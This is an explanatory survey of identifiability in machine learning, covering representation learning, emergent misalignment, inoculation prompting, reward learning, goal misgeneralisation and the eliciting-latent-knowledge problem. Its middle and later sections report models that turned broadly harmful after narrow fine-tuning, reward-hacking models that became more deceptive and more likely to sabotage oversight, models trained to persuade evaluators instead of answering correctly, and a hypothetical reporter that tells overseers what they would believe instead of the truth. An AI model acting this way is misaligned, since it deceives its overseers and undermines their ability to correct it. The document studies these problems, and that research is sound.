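Buchholz and colleagues expect such failures to be rare but prove only a local result. Smoothly deforming the true mixing function, while leaving it unchanged near the edges of the factors' range, must either take it outside the class or change the data it produces. Wrong solutions can still exist, but no such deformation can connect them to the true one.

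Requiring f to preserve volume hardly helps, because rival solutions survive even if the analyst knows the exact distribution of the factors. The twisted square described earlier is an example, since turning each circle by its own angle leaves every area unchanged. Volume preservation places only one constraint on the derivative at each point, whereas angle preservation places 54 when there are ten factors.

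### Breaking the remaining symmetries

Many neural networks compute piecewise-affine functions, which divide the input space into regions and apply a linear map plus a constant shift in each. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, proves that models with such decoders can be identifiable without labels if the latent factors come from a mixture of Gaussian clouds. The theorem has three main conditions:

- No affine map other than the identity turns the mixture into itself.
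- Each piece of the decoder has a boundary in the data where it alone starts or stops contributing.
- No two combinations of a cloud and a piece produce the same Gaussian in the data.

If another model of the same kind also meets the third condition and matches the data distribution exactly, its decoder and latent distribution must equal the true ones up to a single affine map. If the factors are also independent within each cloud in both models, only their order, scale and zero points remain undetermined. Recovering the exact factors behind each data point also requires that the decoder never map two different sets of factors to the same output.

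A small example shows how a mixture can lose its symmetries. A round cloud centred at (0, 0) looks the same after any rotation about that point. Suppose the mixture also has a second cloud with fewer points, centred at (1, 1) and stretched horizontally. A symmetry of the mixture must preserve the round cloud, so it can only be a rotation or reflection about (0, 0). It must also keep (1, 1) in place, which leaves only the reflection that swaps the two coordinates. But this reflection would make the horizontal stretch vertical, so no symmetry remains. Two unlabelled clouds are typically enough for Wu's first condition, whereas the iVAE theorem needs more labelled conditions as the number of factors grows.

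These guarantees hold only if the true mixing function belongs to the assumed class. If it doesn't, the restriction may still give a unique answer, as least squares does when it fits a straight line to a curve, but that answer will be wrong. The theorems also concern models that reproduce the whole distribution of the data, not classifiers trained on labels. Separate extractors are a comparable restriction for classifiers, and in the driving example they eliminated every shortcut.

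### Data with two simple explanations

Researchers call training's tendency to find simple functions "simplicity bias." For example, the models in the parity task reduced ten digits to "odd" and "even." But data can have more than one simple explanation. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of y = |x|, observed only between −1 and 1. A repeating triangle wave fits the same data perfectly. Neither function is clearly simpler, but at x = 2, |x| equals 2 and the wave equals 0. The better choice may depend on what the experimenter had in mind.

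Ordinary training may find neither solution. According to Lehman and Stanley, most standard networks trained from scratch on this function don't extend it systematically outside the interval.

### The same picture from two kinds of network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the internals of networks that produce the same outputs. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, and researchers can also display each hidden unit's activity as a picture.

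Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing favourites from 15 variants. Kumar and colleagues took three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and converted them to a standard layered form without changing what they compute. They then gave the same architectures random weights and trained them by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the pictures. The resulting copies of the skull looked identical to the original.

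In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears early and the later layers build on it. None of the 12 layers before the trained network's output represents the two halves as symmetric. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one concept, and entangled because concepts that should be independent affect each other.

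The trained network might have had an orderly representation hidden by a linear change of coordinates. The researchers checked this by redrawing its hidden activity along the principal components, but the activity looked only slightly more organised. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Again, only the evolved network produced meaningful variations.

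The evidence is three pictures, and the researchers judged the results by eye. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the evolved networks reflect many generations of human choices. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that this order of learning matters. They cite a 2011 experiment in which the evolutionary algorithm was given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human guidance. It produced more bloated networks, which suggests that aiming directly at a target may be part of the cause.

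Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had no single procedure for addition, but a model with one would have given different answers, so the two would not be equally accurate solutions. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, possibly because it had unified its procedures or because it had separate procedures for more cases.

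Differences between networks that do not affect their outputs can matter once training continues. Lehman and Stanley built networks by hand that compute |x| using one shared slope for both sides, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. They repeatedly fine-tuned each network towards a different slope and back, using only positive inputs, then tested it on negative ones. The hand-built networks forgot much less, because an update to the shared slope changes both sides together. But a large enough change in the target slope broke the hand-built networks' shared structure.

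### Changing which solution training finds

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly comparison in *Are UFOs Real?*, then tried to make gradient descent find a more orderly solution. They trained a small second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity. The first network had to draw the butterfly while keeping its activity easy to reconstruct. In one version, the second network compressed each hidden unit's activity across all 65,536 pixels into two numbers.

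In successful runs, more hidden units were symmetric and more showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. However, the results depended on the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested the penalty on division modulo 97, a task with 9,312 possible problems. They trained a small transformer on half the problems and tested it on the rest. Such networks often show "grokking", in which they fit the training examples long before they generalise. In one run with weight decay, the network solved at least 99% of the training problems within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 steps to do as well on the test problems. For most of that time, one could not tell from its training accuracy whether it had memorised answers or learned division.

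The table shows the results over eight runs for each method, with the penalty applied to the network's attention weights.

| Training method | Median steps to 99% accuracy on new problems | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay or penalty | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Reconstruction penalty | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Both | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

The training problems were the same in every case, so the developer's choice of penalty strongly affected how soon the general solution appeared. The penalty can also hinder generalisation. When the researchers applied one version to the hidden units without weight decay, only one run in eight generalised within four million steps. The penalty also adds computation to each step, because the second network has to be trained too.

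### When narrow examples teach a general trait

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on bad advice about car repairs. The model could learn to give bad advice about cars or to be harmful in general, and both fit the examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can learn the general behavior. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

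Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested how general the effect is. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers with the help of a language model. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any domain made it misaligned on 44 unrelated prompts, while training on correct answers did not.

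Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with outcome supervision alone. A grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in four domains, and the model became broadly misaligned in many of the tests. A single score contains far less information than a written answer, so the reward could not have described a malicious character in detail. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

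Their study of GPT-4o's internals supports this explanation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations during ordinary text prediction and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. One of these features corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced misalignment. Fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

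If the general solution is easier for training to reach, a narrow one should be hard to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues that found this, using measures of efficiency and stability. They then looked for a narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They tried 29 schedules, according to the paper's conference abstract, and no run combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on other topics. But the test covered one model and one topic, and Zhang and colleagues note that all the runs may have ended at the same solution.

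Fine-tuned models acquire the general trait only partially, and its form varies between them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. Wang and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting flaws in real coding tasks. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

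Superficial details of the data also matter. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could permanently cure a misaligned model, but this was largely an effect of differences in response length. When the researchers equalized the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested. Rival explanations attribute it to a latent persona, the intent implied by the data, or properties of the training process.

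### Same answers, different instructions

Adding one sentence to each training example can be enough for training to reach a narrower solution. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to other topics. The researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, without changing the questions or answers. When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in English, still often in capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

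The instruction is part of the input, so the two training sets differ. The examples with the instruction show only how the model should respond when told to speak Spanish. They don't determine what it should do otherwise, and a model that always spoke Spanish would fit them perfectly. The choice of English therefore comes from inductive bias, in particular from what the model already does without the instruction.

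Tan and colleagues used the same method against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code or on examples of cheating on tasks. It also worked for a dataset of unusual artistic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on that dataset had made models misaligned even though none of its answers were harmful. In all three cases, the models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction.

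The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, telling the model that its code often has a subtle error worked, but a similar instruction that didn't mention the error did not. Tan and colleagues propose that the right instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change its behaviour everywhere. In one test, they taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

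The method doesn't always remove the unwanted trait. Instructions such as "You write insecure code", which did not appear in training, could still bring out broad misalignment in the treated models. The method can also suppress traits it wasn't meant to. With GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish made the model worse at learning to write in capital letters. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a test in which training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. With the right instruction, the model learned almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity, but the paper also reports cases where the method overshot.

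### Can an overseer rely on the bias?

If training reliably produces one kind of solution, a developer can study that tendency on tasks where the right concepts are known and use it to predict what a model will learn elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that it does. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice in each of eight unrelated domains changed it in the same general direction, and the features that became more active were consistent enough to separate misaligned models from aligned ones. The broad agreement between separately trained language models also suggests that the solution training produces isn't random.

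But training can reliably produce the wrong concept. Suppose the gas alarm receives the pressure directly from a gauge but must infer the temperature from a blurry thermal image. Copying a number is much easier than interpreting an image, so a bias towards simple solutions would favour pressure. Repeated training runs might then all learn pressure, which would be statistical identifiability without structural identifiability.

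Predicting the bias also requires knowing what is simple for a particular network. The fractured skull shows that gradient descent does not always find the tidiest internal structure, even when the architecture allows it. In the fine-tuning experiments, what was easiest to learn seems to have depended on what the model had already learned. A network that could already read temperatures from thermal images might find temperature as easy to use as pressure, so two networks with different training histories could learn different concepts from the same verdicts.

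The experiments with penalties and instructions show that developers can influence the choice, but they first have to know which solution they want to avoid. The instruction about insecure code worked only when it mentioned the flaw, and a developer who hasn't noticed that pressure and temperature always rise together has no reason to train the alarm not to use pressure.

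## Can reward for results fix an agent's model of the world and its goals?

Suppose the engineers replace the gas alarm, which only gives verdicts, with an agent that opens and closes valves, and reward the agent at the end of each day if the tank stayed safe. The overseer may want to know how the agent expects the tank to respond and what the agent is trying to achieve. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to earn a high return, which is the total reward over an episode.

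A return is a single number for a whole sequence of actions. It carries less information than the label probabilities that make linear identifiability possible, which give one equation for each pair of labels on every input. A policy that vents gas early can get the same return as one that cools the tank, so the reward doesn't determine which policy the agent learns. Similarly, pass/fail rewards don't determine a language model's distribution over tokens.

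### Many reward functions, one best policy

Different reward functions can also favour the same policy. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot. It can deliver a small parcel for 5 points, or drive to a warehouse for 0 points and then deliver a large parcel for 10. Either delivery ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward loses 10% of its value for each step of delay. The return is therefore 5 for the small parcel and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the large one, so the robot should go to the warehouse.

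Now give each place s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is 2 at the depot, 20 at the warehouse and 0 wherever an episode ends, the small parcel now earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, the drive to the warehouse earns 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16, and the large parcel earns 10 − 20 = −10. The return is therefore 3 for the small parcel and 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7 for the warehouse route. Both returns have fallen by 2, the depot's potential, so the warehouse route is still 4 points better.

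Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this change, called potential shaping, preserves the best policies in every environment. But anyone who read the new rewards as a description of the robot's goals would think it aims to be in warehouses and to avoid delivering large parcels.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how far unlimited data of various kinds can determine a reward function.

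| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete episodes | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for steps that no episode can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps that no episode can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
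| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

In the noisy comparisons, a judge usually prefers the option with the higher return but sometimes makes a mistake. In a standard model, the judge might choose the better option 73% of the time when its return is one point higher and 95% of the time when it is three points higher. The error rate therefore indicates how large the difference is, whereas a judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the ranking.

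Comparisons of fragments can include single steps, so they resemble process supervision, and they remove the shaping ambiguity left by comparisons of complete episodes. This ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is to find the best policy in the same environment, but other ambiguities can matter when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 6 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 10 and 0, so the agent's choices in training cannot distinguish them. If the second outcome always occurs after deployment, the action is worth 6 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that such data can leave the learned reward completely unconstrained for every action whose consequences have changed. The result requires the reward to depend on an action's outcome, not only on the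 action and the state in which the agent took it.

### Bad at cooling or good at heating?

Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour also requires assuming how competent it is. An agent that lets a tank overheat may be trying to heat it, or may be trying to keep it cool and failing.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for machines that try to learn what people want. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns reward functions into policies. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is chosen to match. For example, the planner may ignore rewards and always produce π, and the reward can then be zero everywhere. Or the planner may maximise immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever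 π does and 0 for anything else. Negating both parts of the true pair also produces π, and describes a person who has the opposite goals and reliably acts against them.

Observing a perfectly rational agent in more environments can reduce the ambiguity about its reward. Observing more environments cannot help here, because each of these pairs reproduces the entire policy.

Choosing the simplest pair does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any such program can generate π with a few extra instructions, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The first two artificial pairs take only slightly longer programs than π, so they are close to the minimum. The negated pair adds only two minus signs to the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is well above the minimum,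 because it has to specify which habits are biases and how strong each bias is.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a policy, particularly if the behaviour comes from goals and planning. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physical theory could put all of history into its initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, but people don't usually consider this a reason to give up on simplicity in physics.

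These replies don't deal with the negated pair, which is almost as simple as the true one even if the conjecture is false. The comparison with physics is also imperfect. All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so any of them will do for someone who only wants predictions, but an overseer who wants to know the agent's goal needs the true pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's aims. The developer of a trained agent can assume that it is probably good at something that earned reward in training, because training favoured policies that earned reward. This assumption makes it unlikely that an agent with a perfect safety record has been trying and failing to overheat the tank, but it does not distinguish between goals that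 would have earned the same reward.

### Robust agents need a causal model

Reward for results can do more to fix an agent's model of its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned how the relevant variables affect one another.

Their agent makes one decision, which affects its score but not the environment, as with the alarm. The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment. When the environment changes, the agent knows which change has occurred and must choose well without further training. The changes include every intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value or remaps its values, and every random mixture of such interventions. Except in finely tuned environments, the agent's decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and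 the probabilities of all the variables that influence its score, even those it cannot observe.

The proof looks for mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the alarm scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and let h be the unknown probability that the gas is hot after the valve opens. We tell the alarm that someone will open the valve with probability 1 − q and otherwise force the gas to be cold. An optimal alarm sounds as long as

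(1 − q)h > ½.

If it stops sounding when q passes 0.375, then h = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Other mixtures reveal other probabilities.

An imperfect agent has some regret, which is the gap between its expected score and the best possible score. Richens and Everitt proved that, for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows at most in proportion to the regret, although the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. They tested the procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with only two hidden yes-or-no variables.

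The theorem assumes the agent is already robust, and does not show that reward training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal relation from training data that don't identify it. An agent trained only on the sealed tank could earn every reward without learning what happens when the valve sticks. To find out whether the agent is robust enough for the theorem to apply, the overseer would have to test it under many interventions.

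### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

An agent that can pursue many goals reveals something about its environment even if the environment never changes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action stays constant over time.

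The agent receives a goal, such as reaching several states in order, and follows a fixed policy for it. The depth of a goal is the number of steps, or subgoals, in the sequence. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An algorithm that sees only the policy can then produce an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

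The algorithm gives the agent goals that can each be met in two incompatible ways, and the agent must commit to one at the start. For example, one way might require a valve to stick at most r times in 100 attempts, and the other might require it to stick more than r times. A competent agent commits to whichever is more likely. We can estimate how often the valve sticks by varying r and seeing where the agent's choice changes.

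For an optimal agent with n = 101 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent is only guaranteed half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.10, which is still fairly accurate. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the limit is about 0.014 even for an optimal agent, so the agent's competence does not guarantee that it distinguishes a 1% risk from no risk. This matters because the overseer may be worried about a rare failure, such as a valve that seldom sticks.

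This result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach in a single step even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents violated the theorem's main assumption because they always failed completely on some goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to partially observed environments, stochastic policies, and less general agents.

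The algorithm recovers a table of transition probabilities between states that the experimenter has defined. Richens and colleagues make clear that the table doesn't show how the agent uses this information, or whether it plans with it. The table also doesn't show how the agent stores the information. Since the algorithm has access only to the policy, two agents with the same policy yield the same table, whatever their internal concepts.

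The table can also omit causal relations between variables that change together. It may predict tomorrow's temperature and pressure after every action without showing which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### What training behaviour predicts about new situations

An overseer usually sees an agent in only a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what its behaviour there reveals about its decisions elsewhere. They assume that the agent maximises its expected score according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

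In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure reading. Treatment A helps half of these patients and treatment B helps all of them, which amounts to 20% and 40% of all patients. Suppose every patient also takes a second drug that produces this reading. The training data do not show how the other 60% would respond, so treatment A could help from 20% to 80% of all patients, and treatment B from 40% to 100%.

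Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on all the training data. In the first, treatment A would help 20% of patients taking the second drug and treatment B would help 80%. In the second, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI would choose B under the first model and A under the second, so an observer who has seen only its behaviour in training can't rule out either choice.

The prediction would be easier if the reading had been common in training. If 90% of patients had shown it, with the same success rates among them, treatment A would help between 45% and 55% of patients taking the second drug, and treatment B between 90% and 100%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose B. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that some variable's mechanism will change, and not how, cannot rule out any decision.

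These results assume that the AI is maximising the score the observer measures. If it has learned a proxy goal instead, the uncertainty increases. In the original example, treatment B's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. If the AI's own measure of success agrees with at least 90% of the successes the observer records in training, the range for B's advantage on that measure widens to between −64 and +82 points. If there is no known relation between the two measures, behaviour in training provides no information about the choice.

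Bellot and colleagues also show that some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even when the score is known. From behaviour, we can set limits on how much harm the AI believes its decisions cause. But we can't tell whether it believes that a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group, which is one definition of unfairness.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

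*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it "goal-environment ambiguity" when different goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the end, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). In another test, agents learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right of a maze, and they kept going there after the cheese was moved. In a third test, agents needed keys to open chests and trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were more common than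 chests, the agents collected all the keys, even though half were useless.

The reward was correct in all three cases, because the agents earned it by reaching the coin, eating the cheese or opening the chests. But the training levels didn't distinguish these goals from the alternatives.

*Institutional AI* treats the results as evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously. They also fit a weaker interpretation, in which the agent has learned a habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) at least provides evidence against simple incompetence. The researchers scored agents on both the true goal and the suspected proxy goal, which they never used in training. Agents that did badly on the true goal could often still pursue the proxy. In the keys-and-chests game, where a proxy goal is hard to define, the researchers instead counted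 the keys agents carried. The levels that separated the two goals had at most three reachable chests, so carrying more than three keys would suggest that an agent put too much weight on collecting them.

The evidence for language models is harder to interpret. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places emergent misalignment in the same broad category of unintended generalisation. But when o3-mini became misaligned through reward alone, the reward was deliberately bad, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct.

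The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. The report classifies this as goal misspecification because the feedback was an imperfect proxy for correctness. In ordinary use, an overseer who sees only favorable verdicts may be unable to tell whether a model has learned a wrong goal from a good reward or the right goal from a bad reward.

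*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that in long tasks, a small difference between the intended and learned goals can affect many actions before anyone notices. This is plausible, but a clean test would need two goals that earn the same reward in training and clearly different rewards afterwards. Such a pair is easy to set up when the intended goal is reaching a coin, but much harder when it is something like being helpful.

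### Does grading each step provide more information?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that when an agent learns from a fixed collection of past episodes, process supervision does not necessarily need far less data than outcome supervision, even though it provides a score for every step.

Their method finds step rewards whose totals match the observed returns as closely as possible, then uses these to train a policy. Suppose there are N episodes of H steps, and K candidate reward functions that include the true one. With probability at least 1 − ε, the error in the estimated return of a new policy is at most on the order of

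H^(3/2) √(C log(K/ε) / N).

The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the old policy, which produced the data. If the old policy chooses randomly between two actions at each of 20 steps and the new one always takes the first, C can be as low as 2. But the new policy's complete sequence of actions is about a million times less likely under the old policy. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that only C matters, so outcome supervision needs at most moderately more data than process supervision.

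The proof relies on the state containing everything relevant to what happens next. If errors in the estimated rewards varied widely across paths to the same state, the errors after that state could not reliably cancel them, and the totals would not match.

This advantage largely disappears for language models that choose one token at a time. As Jia and colleagues note, the state is then the whole text so far, so covering the states essentially means covering complete sequences. In the same example, C would be about a million. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when an agent collects its own data during training, outcome feedback can require exponentially more data than feedback on each step.

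Even when outcome supervision and step-level supervision are equally good for learning a policy, they provide different information. In a two-step task, if we add 0.4 points to the reward for every first step and subtract 0.4 from every second step, all the totals stay the same, which is another example of potential shaping. We can therefore tell which step deserves the credit from true step scores, but not from outcome data.

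Human scores for each step are expensive, so developers often estimate step scores from outcomes by letting a model continue many times from the same point and recording how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that an action's advantage, meaning how much better its expected result is than the policy's average from that point, is a valid step reward for finding the best policy. Using the expected result itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy. But the advantage measures only whether a step helps produce the right result, so a false step that usually leads to the right answer can still get a high score.

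Independent human scores can reveal a false step, but they are still based on what the agent writes or does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for step rewards comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that these rewards can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. In the sealed tank, an agent that tracks pressure and one that tracks temperature could make the same valve adjustments, so an engineer who graded every adjustment would give them the same scores.

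## Can answers alone show whether a model reports what it knows?

When an agent's valve adjustments don't show whether it tracks pressure or temperature, asking it how hot the gas is may not settle the question either. The answer is another output, and an engineer can train the agent only on questions whose answers someone can check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to make a model report the facts behind its predictions when nobody can verify those facts. They don't define knowledge formally, but in the clearest cases, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact and improves the model's predictions.

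### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people will like. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake picture in front of the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the fake, even though the footage shows a diamond that looks safe.

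The developers therefore add a reporter, a second head that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases that people can label with confidence. At least two reporters fit these labels. The direct translator finds the variables that represent the diamond and converts them into an answer. The human simulator computes what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted footage.

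| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | no | no | no |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera, then takes the diamond | no | no | no |
| A thief installs a perfect fake picture, then takes the diamond | no | no | yes |

People can reliably label only the first three cases, and the reporters agree on all three. Like a reasoning shortcut, the human simulator gets every label right using the wrong concept. That concept, what a person would conclude, also produced the labels, so if people make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator does.

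Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe a coherent case in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show how often it would fail in practice. They find it plausible that simple training would work, because the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer.

### Labels from someone who knows more

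A better dataset would include cases that fool an observer but have correct labels. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get one.

First, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, and so will a reporter that simulates this observer. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100 flaws can match the operator's labels. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

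AI assistants could help people understand more physics. But even if these assistants are honest, gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with fewer resources than any process that produces explanations. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why. When resources are limited, the predictor could contain knowledge that people and their assistants still lack.

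The third proposal, imitative generalization, searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that most improves their predictions. But the best model might have no variable for "diamond", so someone who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to label anything else.

### Translating between two sets of concepts

This last problem leads to ontology identification, the task of mapping an AI's concepts to human ones. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its work on the vault, describes this mapping as the core difficulty.

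Some mappings from the predictor's variables to ours are easy to write down. If a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag", and the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator can check each point to find which description fits. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, where the predictor's variables are neither more detailed nor more general versions of ours, and may not look like concepts at all. They point out that researchers can recognise some of the computations inside large language models but cannot recognise many others.

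Linear identifiability means that every good predictor has the same representation up to a linear map. If this held, people would still have to find a translation for one predictor, but they could then carry it over to any other by finding the linear map between the two.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

When labels can't separate the two reporters, a penalty might still make training prefer the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues examine five.

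A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator over the human simulator only when the predictor's concepts are close enough to ours. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whose size is fixed. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but the dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator may have to build up atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can count the people in a room. At some point the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

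Penalizing computation time has a similar problem. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, but if the predictor is large enough, reading off the answer may take longer than simulating a person. The penalty could still favor the direct translator if the training questions required very hard inference from the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset that does this, so they consider the idea more promising than the earlier ones.

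They also consider penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late, because the human simulator seems to need the finished footage, which comes last. But a thief might first tamper with the camera, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet determined whether the theft takes place. A reporter that says "yes" as soon as the diamond is safe *or* people will think so can answer earlier than an honest one, so the penalty can favour it.

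The direct translator works with only one predictor because it depends on where that predictor stores each concept, whereas the human simulator works with any predictor that produces footage. Training could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few simple laws would.

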